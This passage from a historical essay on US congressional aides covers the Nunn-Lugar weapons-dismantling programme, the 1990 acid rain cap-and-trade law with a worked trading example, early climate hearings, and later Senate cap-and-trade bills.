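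The act was also vague about whether the "nuclear weapons" to be destroyed were missiles and bombers or the warheads themselves. Cheney and several senators assumed that American money would help take warheads apart. Russian officials didn't want Americans near that work, and in the early years the programme paid to cut up missiles, submarines and bombers instead. Newman thinks that opponents could have used this to damage the programme, but that few members of Congress knew or cared about the difference.

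### Why the second attempt succeeded

Soskis points out that the failure of Nunn-Aspin is a rough experimental control, since much the same idea failed in mid-November and passed later that month. In between, the senators heard Carter's briefing, and many changed their minds. Nunn and Lugar called the shift the most abrupt change in Senate opinion they had ever seen. The three senior Republicans on Nunn's committee, whose party had opposed Nunn-Aspin in conference, all joined the effort.

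But more changed in those 12 days than the evidence senators had heard. Nunn had gained a respected Republican partner. The total had fallen, senators could vote on the weapons money separately, and the bill went through an ordinary floor vote instead of a closed conference. No one can say how many of the 86 votes the briefing won, and Carter and Perry themselves wrote that the senators at the breakfast had other motives besides the danger of loose weapons.

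Visits by Soviet officials probably mattered as well. Between late October and mid-November, four of them, including Viktor Mikhailov, a senior atomic energy official, came to Washington to ask for help. Mikhailov told a group of senators that his country had to destroy 15,000 warheads, "plus or minus 5,000", and had neither the money nor the buildings to do it. Lugar later gave these warnings more credit than he gave the experts. Accounts of the timing differ, though. Newman places the visits just after the withdrawal of Nunn-Aspin, but another account in Soskis's collection has Mikhailov briefing senators around 24 October, almost three weeks before it. If the second account is right, his warning did not prevent the withdrawal.

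There is good evidence that the aides already had the main idea. Carter and Perry had reason to claim it for themselves, yet they wrote that Nunn, Lugar and their three aides "were working on a similar scheme" when they met. Nunn-Aspin, which the conferees had considered before Carter's briefing, also included help with transporting, storing and dismantling weapons. Combs wrote that the Harvard study reinforced what Nunn already believed. The study supplied technical detail and an outside authority senators could cite. A former member of the Harvard team said that Congress might have lacked the content for its response without the study, and that the scholars would never have got their ideas into law without the senators' legislative skill.

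Soskis concludes that Nunn could perhaps have passed a similar bill without the study, but "almost undoubtedly not as fast", and that the delay might have left nuclear material unsecured. Soskis seems right that a similar bill might have passed. Congress passed a broad aid law for the former Soviet states in October 1992, after Bush asked for one, and Nunn would have had a good chance of including weapons money in it.

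It is less clear how much harm a delay would have done. The Pentagon spent very little in the first year anyway, and Russia had brought all the Soviet short-range nuclear weapons back to its territory by May 1992 without American help. Passing the law early probably helped more with diplomacy. That same month, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus promised to give up the long-range weapons on their soil, and American negotiators could offer them money Congress had already approved.

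The Soviet collapse made the law possible, and Lugar's support and the repackaging probably brought in most of the Republicans. Bell, Combs and Myers made sure a workable text was ready within days, just before Congress went home for the year. They may also be the reason the programme could operate in Russia at all, because a rushed bill with Helms's original conditions might well have passed by the same margin.

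### Slow spending, 1992–1994

Congress passed the law during a crisis. The aides had prepared for years, but they didn't have to keep a bill alive through a decade of indifference, as some climate staff later did. Attention fell afterwards, once the Soviet Union was gone and no weapon was known to have gone missing. Senate staff told Newman that between 12 and 24 members of Congress cared about any given arms control treaty, and he found that about as many cared about this programme. House staff described an unwritten rule that members should oppose anything that doesn't particularly interest them, because its supporters may then offer a favour in return for their vote.

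In March 1992 Bell, Combs and Myers went to Russia and Ukraine with Nunn, Lugar, two other senators, Carter, Perry and Hamburg, on a trip Carnegie helped pay for. After they returned, Nunn and Lugar persuaded Congress to let the programme also pay for converting arms factories, cleaning up military sites and housing missile officers. Missile bases could not close until the officers had housing, because Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian law did not allow the military to discharge officers who had nowhere to live.

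Meanwhile the Pentagon was barely spending the money. After certifying a country, American officials had to negotiate a general legal agreement with it, then a separate agreement for each kind of project, and had to notify Congress 15 days before committing funds. The transfer authority slowed spending further because, Newman found, the money came out of the operations and maintenance budget, whose managers resisted. Procurement lawyers worried about doing business in a country with a huge black market. Aspin thought Bush's officials disliked the programme because it hadn't been their idea.

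Congress had authorised $800 million for fiscal 1992 and 1993, and $330 million of it expired before the Pentagon could use it. In 1993 the House Appropriations Committee voted to provide nothing for the next year, reasoning that the programme didn't need more money if it couldn't spend what it had. Nunn, Lugar and the new Clinton administration got that decision reversed. In 1994 Murtha, who had helped pass the original law, tried to remove all the money for the same reason, and the supporters restored it again.

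The programme's position improved once its designers joined the executive branch. Aspin became Clinton's first defence secretary, and Perry, his deputy, succeeded him. Carter took charge of the programme as an assistant secretary. Bell joined the National Security Council staff to direct defence policy and arms control. Laura Holgate, who had been Carter's assistant at Harvard, later ran the programme at the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. From fiscal 1994 the programme also had its own line in the defence budget, so it no longer had to take money from other accounts, though the separate line made it easier for opponents to find.

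Officials kept asking for about $400 million a year, the amount left after the negotiations of 1991. Congress's auditors reported in 1994 that officials requested this amount because they believed Congress would accept it. It was less than 0.2 percent of the defence budget and attracted little notice. But nobody had worked out what the whole job would cost, and Congress did not require a multiyear plan until October 1994.

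### Restrictions and certification fights

Congress set no spending limits on individual projects in the first year, but by fiscal 1997 it had imposed 12 limits and two bans. Most reflected a suspicion that the programme was foreign aid in disguise. Military groups sent the Senate Armed Services Committee many postcards and letters complaining that the programme was paying for Russian officers' houses while the Pentagon was closing bases at home. Congress also stopped providing new money for the fund that supported factory conversion. The parts that Nunn and Lugar had added after the 1992 trip were the hardest to defend.

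Supporters answered that the money went to American corporations, as a Pentagon official assured a House committee in 1995. The original act directed the Pentagon to use American technology and technicians where feasible, and American firms received about 95 percent of the work. This slowed projects and annoyed the recipient countries, which could often have done the work more cheaply. A specialist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Newman that supporters should have gone further and shown members a map of the contractors. Combs later said that John Deutch, then the deputy defense secretary, also protected several projects by moving them to other departments, where House critics objected to them less.

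A few restrictions did some good. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, tied $75 million for a plutonium storage site to a Russian commitment to stop making plutonium for weapons. He wanted to push the administration into raising the subject, and partly because of his amendment Russia agreed in 1994 to end production by 2000. (It missed that date by about ten years.)

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and cut the programme to $300 million for fiscal 1996, though the House committee had wanted $200 million. In 1995 Robert Dornan, a California Republican, targeted the staff compromise. His amendment would have deleted the words "committed to" from the certification requirement and blocked the money until the President certified that Russia had ended its biological weapons research. Newman judged that deleting those two words would have made certification virtually impossible.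 The House passed the amendment by 244 to 180, but House-Senate negotiators removed it.

The next year Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, proposed ten conditions instead of six, including an end to the war in Chechnya and to Russian intelligence sharing with Cuba. Newspapers had just reported that Russia was building a vast underground military complex in the Urals, so he could ask why a country that could afford this needed American money to dismantle missiles. Cabinet secretaries, the vice president's office and a coalition of outside groups lobbied against him, and he lost 202 to 220. If ten House members had switched sides, his conditions would have passed and probably shut the programme down. Five years earlier, only eight senators had opposed it.

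Solomon's argument about money was serious. If Russia would have dismantled a missile anyway, American payment for the work left it with more to spend on new weapons. But a bankrupt Russian government would probably have left many of those missiles in place for years, and the United States could check that the ones it paid for were gone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 1996 that the urgent need had passed and that the programme had done relatively little. Cato was right that the programme had not destroyed warheads, but the last nuclear missiles left Belarus that November, eight months after its paper, so at least some of the urgent work was still going on.

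A country that failed certification could lose aid. Belarus lost its eligibility in February 1997 because its president, Alexander Lukashenko, was dismantling its young democracy. Belarus had by then given up all its nuclear weapons, and Newman wondered whether Washington would have been so strict with Russia. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration refused to certify that Russia was even "committed to" obeying the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and new projects stopped until Congress let the President waive the conditions. Lugar spent several more years trying to get rid of the conditions. Congress repealed them in 2007, more than 15 years after Bell, Combs and Myers had helped settle the wording in a few days.

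### Myers's son and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency

Nunn retired in January 1997, and his aides' positions in the Senate ended. Lugar stayed until 2013, which gave his staff unusual continuity. Marty Morris was his chief of staff for 23 years and worked on the programme from the start. Kenneth Myers III joined Lugar's office in 1995 as his senior assistant for national security (National Security Archive, 2021). When Lugar became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee again in 2003, Myers moved to the committee staff, where he covered the former Soviet Union, arms control and Nunn-Lugar until 2009.

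Much of this work went into maintaining attention and knowledge. In a 2016 speech Lugar said that priorities change with each administration, newer problems draw attention away, and Congress and the agencies lose knowledge as people leave. In response, he kept telling committees, the White House and the agencies which threats the programme had removed and which remained. He and his aides travelled repeatedly to Russian bases and weapons plants, and his office published a running count of what the programme had destroyed.

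They also had a few legislative successes in these years. In 2003 Congress allowed the programme to spend some of its money outside the former Soviet Union. Albania was the first country to benefit, and its old stock of chemical weapons was destroyed by 2007. The work went more slowly in Russia. Congress had refused for two years to pay for a plant to destroy nerve gas at Shchuchye, near the border with Kazakhstan, and the plant did not open until 2009.

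By December 2009, according to the count that Soskis reproduces, the programme had helped to eliminate 768 land-based long-range missiles, 651 submarine-launched missiles, 155 bombers, 32 nuclear submarines and 960 tonnes of chemical weapons. The count also lists 7,514 nuclear warheads as dismantled or eliminated, which overstates the American part. Lugar later said that the programme had "deactivated" the warheads. This is a safer description, because removing a warhead from its missile is different from taking the warhead apart, and the Russians did the dismantling largely by themselves. A 1991 arms control treaty also obliged Russia to remove many of these missiles and bombers, so American money sped up reductions that Moscow had already partly promised.

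Myers left the Senate in 2009 to become director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that runs the programme. An aide who has overseen an agency for 14 years knows which of its problems Congress caused, and as its director can work on the rest.

The best example from his time there is Syria. In 2011, as the civil war began, a review found that the United States had no good way to destroy large amounts of liquid chemical weapons in another country, especially a hostile one. The agency developed a portable unit that could do it in less than six months. In August 2013 the Syrian government attacked civilians with nerve gas, and under American and Russian pressure it agreed to give up its declared stockpile. No country in the region would accept the chemicals, so the agency spent 60 days fitting the equipment to a ship. By August 2014 the crew had destroyed 600 tons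 at sea. This is Lugar's account, and he was praising a man who had worked for him, but the order of events supports it, since the agency had the equipment before there was an agreement to use it.

### After Russia left

Russia announced in October 2012 that it would not renew the agreement under which the programme operated there. Russian officials said that their country could now pay for the work on its own, and they disliked an arrangement that gave American contractors tax exemptions and legal protection in Russia. The agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower one kept some nuclear security projects going, but after Russia seized Crimea, Moscow ended most of those at the end of 2014.

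The programme continued even though it had lost its original purpose, or at least its main location. Legal changes that Lugar and his staff had won after 2003 allowed it to work elsewhere, and by 2016 its largest activity was helping countries to secure dangerous germs and detect outbreaks. Much of this work took place in Africa and in former Soviet republics other than Russia. In 2022 Russia claimed that laboratories the programme had supported in Ukraine were developing biological weapons, which the American and Ukrainian governments denied.

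The Pentagon asked for about $280 million for the programme in fiscal 2026, down from about $350 million the year before. After inflation, that is less than a third of what Congress approved in 1991. Biological work still takes the largest share, and the rest goes mostly to nuclear and chemical security and to helping partner governments stop smuggling. Lugar died in 2019. Myers III had left the agency for a defence contractor in 2016, and none of the four aides has been in charge of the programme or on the Senate staff since.

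## Acid rain trading and the first climate hearings, 1981–1992

The Nunn-Lugar aides went from a first draft to a signed law in under a month, whereas aides to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works worked on acid rain for nine years before Congress acted. The law Congress passed in 1990 put a binding limit on power plants' sulphur dioxide emissions. During the same decade, a handful of aides in both chambers arranged the first prominent hearings on global warming and drafted a large climate bill. Congress enacted parts of that bill in 1992, without any limit on carbon dioxide. Several senators and officials dealt with both issues.

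### Acid rain bills, 1981–1988

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and can fall as rain hundreds of miles away. In the 1980s much of the gas came from power plants in the Midwest, while many of the damaged lakes were in New England, New York and Canada. Congress set up a research programme in 1980. The next year George Mitchell, a Maine Democrat, introduced the first bill to control acid rain. It would have given 31 eastern and midwestern states until 1990 to cut ten million tons from their combined sulphur dioxide emissions of about 24 million tons a year.

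The Reagan administration wanted more research before acting. Mitchell asked an official of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when the government would know enough to act. The official expected important findings within two or three years, which might or might not justify doing more. The administration had also promised to propose changes to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, but produced only a list of principles. Resources for the Future's *New Directions for the Clean Air Act* attributes much of the inaction of 1981 to Congress's wait for the promised proposal.

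The Senate committee approved acid rain bills in 1982, 1984 and 1987, under both Republican and Democratic majorities, but none reached the floor. Robert Byrd, the Democratic majority leader in 1987 and 1988, came from West Virginia, which mined high-sulphur coal, and he refused to schedule a vote. In the House, John Dingell of Michigan chaired the responsible committee and worried about how a clean air bill would affect car makers. Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who led the subcommittee, had still not moved his own bill in February 1988 because of Dingell's opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Politics Bars Acid Rain Progress, Meeting Told*. By September, 230 representatives, a majority of the House, had signed a letter urging Dingell to act, as the League of Conservation Voters' *1988 Scorecard Vote* (1988) records, but they still didn't get a vote.

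The 1982 version of the bill would have cut emissions by eight million tons, and the 1987 version would have cut them by twelve million and covered the whole country. To win over Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican, Mitchell agreed to phase in the cuts and to let utilities with plants in several states trade emissions among them. In 1988 he negotiated with Byrd and the coal miners' union over a smaller cut, which several groups attacked. That October he told the Senate that the bill was dead, and he blamed some of its supposed supporters for refusing to compromise.

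Eight weeks later Democratic senators chose Mitchell to succeed Byrd as majority leader. George H. W. Bush, who had campaigned as an environmentalist, won the presidency the same month. Acid rain legislation now had a chance of passing, and Mitchell's committee had seven years of drafts, hearings and objections to work from.

### Who wrote the trading system

In June 1989, Bush announced a clean air proposal that would cut sulphur dioxide emissions in two phases and let power plants trade the right to emit the gas. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* describes it as building on proposals members of Congress made during the 1980s. The size of the cut did build on those proposals, but the trading system came mostly from outside Congress.

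Economists had recommended tradable pollution permits since the 1960s. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group friendlier to markets than most of its allies, applied the idea to acid rain. Its attorney Joseph Goffman and his colleague Daniel Dudek co-authored the original proposal, according to EDF's *Acid Rain Cuts Hold Important, Affordable Lessons For Global Warming*. People connected with EDF also helped start Project 88, a study meant to get environmental policy into the 1988 presidential debates. The University of Pittsburgh Institute of Politics' *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* (2008) traces the project to a conversation that included two EDF board members, Teresa Heinz and Wren Wirth, and their husbands, Senators John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat.

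Goffman then served as associate counsel to the Senate environment committee in 1989 and 1990. According to a speaker biography from the Environmental Law Institute, he was "chiefly responsible" for developing and drafting Title IV, the acid rain part of the 1990 law. The year after the law passed, he went to the EPA, where he oversaw the drafting of the proposed trading rules.

The claim about Title IV is somewhat overstated. One source is a speaker biography, which speakers usually supply themselves, and the other is his former employer. White House staff also worked on acid rain. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library holds acid rain files from John Schmitz in the counsel's office, Nancy Maloley in the policy office and Richard Schmalensee, an economist on the Council of Economic Advisers. The White House's proposal already contained an acid rain title when it reached the Senate in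 August 1989.

But a lot of drafting remained. *Acid Rain, Emissions Trading*, a law review note on the 1989 proposals, describes trading only within set geographic regions, while the final law let plants trade nationwide. Without Goffman, Congress would very probably still have passed some acid rain law with some trading in 1990. His most likely contribution was a market with fewer restrictions and clearer rules.

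### How cap and trade works

Cap and trade sets a legal limit on total emissions and divides it into allowances that polluters may buy and sell. After each year ends, Title IV requires a plant to surrender one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emitted that year.

Suppose two power plants each emit 20,000 tons, and Congress wants to halve the total. The government gives each plant 10,000 allowances. Plant A can cut up to 15,000 tons at $200 a ton by switching to low-sulphur coal. Plant B would have to install equipment that removes sulphur from its smoke, at $600 a ton.

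If the plants cannot trade, each must cut 10,000 tons. If they can, Plant A cuts 15,000 tons and sells its 5,000 spare allowances to Plant B for $400 each. Plant B then holds 15,000 allowances and needs to cut only 5,000 tons.

| | Plant A | Plant B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost without trading | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million |
| Tons cut with trading | 15,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost of those cuts | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |
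| Allowance sale | receives $2 million | pays $2 million | – |
| Final cost with trading | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |

The plants save $2 million between them, and total emissions are 20,000 tons either way. Any price between $200 and $600 would leave both better off, and the price only determines how they split the saving. The regulator doesn't need to know what either plant's cuts cost, which helps because the plants have an incentive to exaggerate those costs.

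People downwind of Plant B do worse, though, because it emits 15,000 tons with trading and would have emitted 10,000 without it. How much that matters depends on how far the pollution spreads and who lives nearby.

### The negotiations of 1990

Mitchell brought the committee's bill to the floor in January 1990. The committee had five members from New England and only one from a coal state, and its bill was stricter than Bush's. Within days Mitchell concluded that he could not beat a filibuster. He withdrew the bill and held about a month of closed meetings in his office with senators and White House officials. Environmental groups, which were not included, were furious. The resulting deal weakened several parts of the bill but strengthened the market provisions for acid rain.

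Byrd, who was no longer majority leader, promised not to filibuster but proposed $500 million in benefits for miners who lost their jobs. Bush threatened to veto the bill if the Senate adopted the amendment. Mitchell opposed it, and it failed by one vote, 49 to 50. The Senate passed the bill on 3 April by 89 to 11. In the House, Dingell became more willing to negotiate after a compromise on vehicle emissions, according to EBSCO. The final version included some money for displaced coal workers, and Bush signed it in November.

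Allowances also gave the negotiators something to offer without spending public money. They could give extra allowances to plants in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, or to companies that installed pollution-control equipment and kept buying high-sulphur coal. In the second phase the total was fixed, so giving one utility more allowances left fewer for the others.

### What Title IV achieved

Title IV was meant to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by ten million tons from their 1980 level, the same amount as in Mitchell's first bill, though from a different baseline. The first phase began in 1995 and covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units. The second began in 2000 and covered nearly all large plants that burned fossil fuels. From 2010 the government could issue power plants no more than 8.95 million allowances a year, roughly half of what they had emitted in 1980. Plants had to measure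 their emissions continuously, and any plant short of allowances paid a fine of $2,000 a ton and had to make up the shortage the next year.

Power plants emitted about 15.7 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990, 8.9 million in 2007 and 5.1 million in 2010. Emissions fell below the final cap three years early, although newer regulations, cheap natural gas and the recession caused much of the later decline. Through the 1990s an allowance usually cost about $200 or less, far below most forecasts.

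Some of the praise for the programme is too generous. The Environmental Defense Fund's *US Program to Cut Acid Rain has Helped the Planet* reported that plants were emitting 30 percent less than the law allowed, but companies could save unused allowances, so many were cutting early in order to emit more after 2000. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes a substantial part of the programme's low cost not to trading but to railroad deregulation, which had made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to plants further east. Schmalensee had worked on the policy in Bush's White House and Robert Stavins had directed Project 88, so neither was neutral, but this finding gives less credit to the approach they had supported.

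They also conclude that the government "did the right thing for the wrong reason", because most of the benefit turned out to be to human health rather than to lakes and forests. That is slightly unfair to Mitchell, who had used health experts' testimony to support his 1987 bill and called the 1990 one a public health bill.

Curtis Moore, a Republican aide to the environment committee in the 1980s, was much less impressed. In *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, he objected that Congress had repealed "old, fundamental and successful provisions" of the earlier law. In a 2004 article, he added that people had widely applauded the trading programme but had hardly ever examined its real effects on cost and innovation. He opened the article with a complaint by Edmund Muskie, the senator behind the original Clean Air Act, that such policies shift the cost of pollution to "people who breathe". The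 fall in total emissions is hard to dispute, but it does not show that stricter rules for every plant would have done worse.

The market did not last. After courts ruled against the EPA, the agency wrote new rules that relied on separate limits, and allowance prices fell almost to zero by 2012. The cap remains in the statute, but emissions are now so far below it that it has little effect.

### Gore's hearings and the ozone hole

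Most of what is known about the climate aides comes from Nathaniel Rich's *Losing Earth*, an account of the years 1979 to 1989 that filled an issue of The New York Times Magazine in August 2018. Rich drew on more than a hundred interviews. Hearing transcripts can only partly check his account, because they record what members and witnesses said but seldom show which aide chose the witnesses.

In 1981 Al Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, became chair of an oversight subcommittee of the House science committee. The subcommittee could hold hearings but could not write laws. Gore wanted a hearing every week, and his staff director, Thomas Grumbly, drew up a list of subjects with obvious victims and villains. Grumbly left out the greenhouse effect because it had neither. Gore, who had learned about it in a college class, wanted it anyway. The idea therefore came from Gore, over his aide's doubts. Grumbly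 judged the audience correctly. At the first hearing, on 31 July 1981, members wandered in and out, and the evening news covered the end of a baseball strike instead.

The second hearing had a narrower aim, to embarrass the White House over its plan to eliminate the Energy Department's research programme on carbon dioxide. Committee aides organised it hurriedly after hearing of the plan. On 25 March 1982 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a nearly empty room that changes larger than natural variation would appear within 10 or 20 years. CBS covered the subject for three minutes that night. The programme largely survived, and Gore could claim credit, although Rich doesn't establish that the hearing saved it. Hansen failed to win back the department's funding for his own research and lost half his staff.

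Attention to climate change collapsed in October 1983, when the National Academy of Sciences published a report with some alarming projections. William Nierenberg, the physicist who chaired the panel, told reporters that the right response was "caution, not panic", and officials cited him as a reason to do nothing beyond research. Exxon, which had been paying for climate studies, also lost interest.

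Moore helped end this lull. In the spring of 1986 he told Rafe Pomerance, a climate lobbyist at the World Resources Institute, that politicians would avoid global warming as long as nobody could offer a solution. Scientists had recently reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and governments were already negotiating a treaty on the chemicals responsible, which also warm the climate. Moore suggested presenting ozone loss and global warming together. He sent Pomerance to John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican on the environment committee, who held two days of hearings that June.

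A NASA scientist showed an animation of the ozone hole growing. The audience filled every seat on the second day, which covered warming, and newspapers ran their first large batch of climate stories since 1983, though some reporters confused warming with ozone depletion. Chafee called for talks with the Soviet Union on an international response, which went well beyond the usual request for more research. Moore had found a way to draw attention to global warming, but he still lacked the solution he said politicians needed.

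### Wirth's hearing and bill

Wirth sat on the Senate energy committee. After it held a climate hearing in November 1987, he asked his legislative assistant, David Harwood, to turn the science into an energy bill. Harwood was on Wirth's personal staff, not the committee's. Hansen had testified at the hearing and concluded that nobody would pay attention to global warming in cold weather.

The next hearing took place during a severe drought on 23 June 1988, when Washington reached 98 degrees Fahrenheit. Wirth's office had told reporters to expect a major statement, and Wirth moved Hansen to the front of the witness list. Hansen said he was 99 percent confident that the warming trend was real, and that it was "changing our climate now". The New York Times put the story across the top of its front page.

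Pomerance wanted to use the publicity to set a target before an international conference in Toronto a few days later. He met with a congressional budget analyst, an energy economist and Harwood, and proposed cutting carbon emissions by 20 percent by 2000. Harwood thought the target was ambitious and had seen no evidence that it could be met. The economist thought it roughly matched studies of energy efficiency, and Pomerance liked how it sounded. Harwood put the figure into Wirth's speech. The conference's final statement called for 20 percent by 2005.

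In *Testimony of Former U.S. Senator Timothy E. Wirth* (2019), Wirth says he introduced the bill a month after the hearing. Its 16 titles covered energy efficiency, renewable energy, natural gas and family planning abroad. It set the 20 percent cut as a national goal, sought an international agreement by 1992, told the Energy Department to plan for lower energy use and ordered a study of a carbon tax. Wirth recalls that 20 senators backed it, including eight Republicans, while Rich counts 13 Democratic and five Republican cosponsors. By either count, it had unusual bipartisan support for a first attempt. But the bill did not cap anyone's emissions or give the government anything to enforce.

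Bush had promised during the campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". His chief of staff, John Sununu, distrusted the climate models and opposed any commitment to cut emissions. In May 1989 the White House budget office rewrote Hansen's testimony for another of Gore's hearings, this time in the Senate. Hansen warned Gore in advance, and Gore had him disown the changes in public. The Pulitzer Center's *May 8 1989 Senate Hearing* preserves part of the exchange. The embarrassment led Sununu to endorse preparations for treaty talks. But that November, at a ministers' conference in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, the American delegation blocked a promise to freeze emissions.

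### How close was a climate law?

Rich argues that the world came "within several signatures" of a binding framework in those years, and that neither the oil industry nor the Republican Party was yet a serious obstacle. He attributes much of the failure to people's unwillingness to make sacrifices for the future. The editor's note to his article similarly claimed that the problem was nearly solved.

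Rich's own evidence suggests a less dramatic conclusion. The Noordwijk statement would have been a basis for negotiating a treaty. A binding treaty would then have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, where Wirth's much milder bill had at most 20 supporters. Rich also describes a Republican administration that tried to end carbon dioxide research in 1982, and another whose chief of staff overruled the head of the EPA in 1989. Particular officials made these decisions over their colleagues' objections, so it seems odd to blame human nature for them.

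Levy (2018), in *Nathaniel Rich's Losing Earth and the Role of William Nierenberg*, also examines why the country did not act, focusing on Nierenberg and other science advisers. Wirth blames industry much more than Rich does. He told Congress that companies began their misinformation campaigns in earnest right after the 1988 hearing, whereas Rich dates the coordinated effort to the end of 1989. The difference matters because most of the chances to act that Rich describes fall within those 18 months. Wirth has his own reasons to think his bill had strong enemies, but Rich himself reports that within six weeks of Hansen's testimony, an Exxon manager was urging the company to emphasise scientific uncertainty.

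None of this refutes Rich's account of Grumbly, Moore and Harwood, which is somewhat reassuring because it is detailed and not especially flattering. But it rests largely on memories about 30 years old, and Pomerance, a central figure in the story, was present at many of the private conversations.

### What Congress passed on climate, and why it stopped there

Bush signed the Global Change Research Act in November 1990, one day after the acid rain law. The act required a federal research programme and regular assessments of how climate change would affect the country. The acid rain law required power plants to measure and report their emissions of carbon dioxide as well as sulphur dioxide. Wirth says that his bill's provisions on efficiency, renewable energy and natural gas became cornerstones of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. That law also created a national inventory of greenhouse gases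 and a register where companies could voluntarily report their reductions.

The same year, Bush agreed to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change at a summit in Rio de Janeiro, and the Senate approved it. Bush had refused a binding target, and rich countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for missing it.

Sununu's record helps to explain the difference. As governor of New Hampshire, he had signed the country's first acid rain law and urged Reagan to halve sulphur pollution. But he thought the climate science was too weak to justify an economic cost that nobody could calculate, and President Bush, who had little interest in the subject, let him decide.

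The cost of cutting carbon dioxide was harder to calculate than the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide. Sulphur dioxide came largely from a few hundred power plants, which could change their coal or install equipment already on the market. Carbon dioxide came from almost every use of coal, oil and gas, and no affordable device could remove it. American sulphur cuts would help American lakes whatever other countries did, but the benefit of American carbon cuts depended partly on what the Soviet Union, China and other countries did. Even people who wanted action struggled to say what it should be. At a 1980 workshop held at Congress's request, experts who took the danger seriously could not agree on wording for a climate policy, as the transcript on Climate Files shows.

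Acid rain legislation also had the support of senators whose states were suffering damage, and one of them became majority leader. By then his committee had approved three bills, and everyone involved knew roughly what the coal states, the miners and the utilities would demand. The climate aides had one bill, which was barely six months old when Bush took office. A better draft would probably not have changed the result while Sununu was in charge, since the acid rain bills had also kept failing under Reagan. But it would have given climate advocates a tested text for the next favourable president. Senate aides did not write detailed bills applying the acid rain model to carbon until the 2000s.

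## The cap-and-trade drafts, 2001–2010

Between 2003 and 2010, congressional aides drafted bills that would have applied the acid rain model to carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases across most of the economy. One passed the House, but none passed the Senate.

| Bill | What it changed | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| McCain-Lieberman, 2003 | First economy-wide carbon cap to reach a Senate vote | Lost, 43–55 |
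| McCain-Lieberman, 2005 | Added subsidies for nuclear power and other technologies | Lost, 38–60 |
| Lieberman-Warner, 2008 | Added a board to control the price of allowances | 48–36, with 60 votes needed to end debate |
| Waxman-Markey, 2009 | Added rules on renewable electricity, efficiency and coal plants | Passed the House, 219–212; no Senate vote |
| Kerry-Lieberman, 2010 | Added offshore drilling and more help for nuclear power | No vote |

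### The McCain-Lieberman votes

In 1997 the Senate resolved 95 to 0 that the United States should not join a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. That was still the Senate's only recorded vote on climate change when Tim Profeta arrived in August 2000 as environmental counsel to Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat. Profeta had degrees in law and environmental management, and he soon became obsessed, in his own word, with climate change. *Pragmatic Problem Solver* (Yeoman 2009) calls him the principal architect of the 2003 bill. The profile appeared in the magazine of Duke University, which employed Profeta by then, but nobody seems to dispute the claim.

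John McCain, the Arizona Republican who sponsored the bill with Lieberman, had taken up the subject separately. During his 2000 presidential campaign, a recent graduate dressed as "Captain Climate Change" followed him around New Hampshire, and McCain began discussing the issue with him at events, according to High Country News. As chairman of the Senate commerce committee, which oversaw the federal climate research programme, McCain also held a series of hearings on the science.

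David McIntosh, who later worked on the same issues for Lieberman, told Yeoman that Profeta saw how to use Lieberman's friendship with McCain to make McCain a leader on climate. Profeta gives the credit to McCain. McIntosh also said that a powerful person's aide should want "them to think it's their idea", which is a good reason not to take Profeta's modesty at face value. But McCain was holding hearings before there was a bill, so Profeta can't have created his interest, though he may well have suggested the partnership.

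The two senators borrowed their strategy from a campaign finance bill they had worked on together. Profeta explains in *Will John McCain Be The Last Republican Leader In The Senate* (2018) that they told their staff to consult every interest and then get a vote as soon as possible, which would force senators to learn about the subject and take a position. Their chance came in the summer of 2003, when Majority Leader Bill Frist, struggling to pass an energy bill, asked for unanimous consent to replace it with the version the Senate had passed the year before.

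Profeta warned the leadership that McCain and Lieberman might object. Then he ran to the staff telephones and called McCain's office, because an objection to a Republican bill would be more effective from a Republican. McCain came to the floor within minutes and demanded a vote on the climate bill, and Frist promised one before the end of the year. The tactic worked because a single senator's objection was enough. Leonard Weiss had relied on the same rule in 1978, when he needed every senator to stay silent.

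The bill covered electricity, manufacturing and transport, which produced about 85 percent of American emissions. To win votes, its sponsors had dropped a second, deeper round of cuts and kept only a freeze on emissions at their 2000 level. The Senate rejected it in October 2003. The 43 senators in favour were 36 Democrats, six Republicans and one independent. In *Naming the Problem* (2013), a study of the cap-and-trade campaign, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol notes that ten Democrats from states that depended on fossil fuels voted against the bill.

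Profeta reasonably thought the loss was useful because every senator now had a public position. McCain and Lieberman added money for nuclear power and other technologies to the 2005 version, hoping to attract Republicans. It got five fewer votes than the first bill, partly because some Democrats who had supported that one objected to the nuclear subsidies. Profeta left the Senate around then to run a new environmental policy institute at Duke.

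### Lieberman-Warner and the price of allowances

McIntosh became Lieberman's counsel in April 2006. He had been a clean air litigator at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group, and had briefly represented Maryland's air pollution agency. McCain was preparing to run for president again, so Lieberman found a new Republican partner, John Warner of Virginia.

Many undecided senators worried about cost. Under a fixed cap, nobody knows in advance what an allowance will sell for, and a hot summer or a natural gas shortage might push the price up sharply. Industry wanted a "safety valve", under which the government would sell extra allowances at a set price. Environmental groups objected that this would let emissions rise above the cap.

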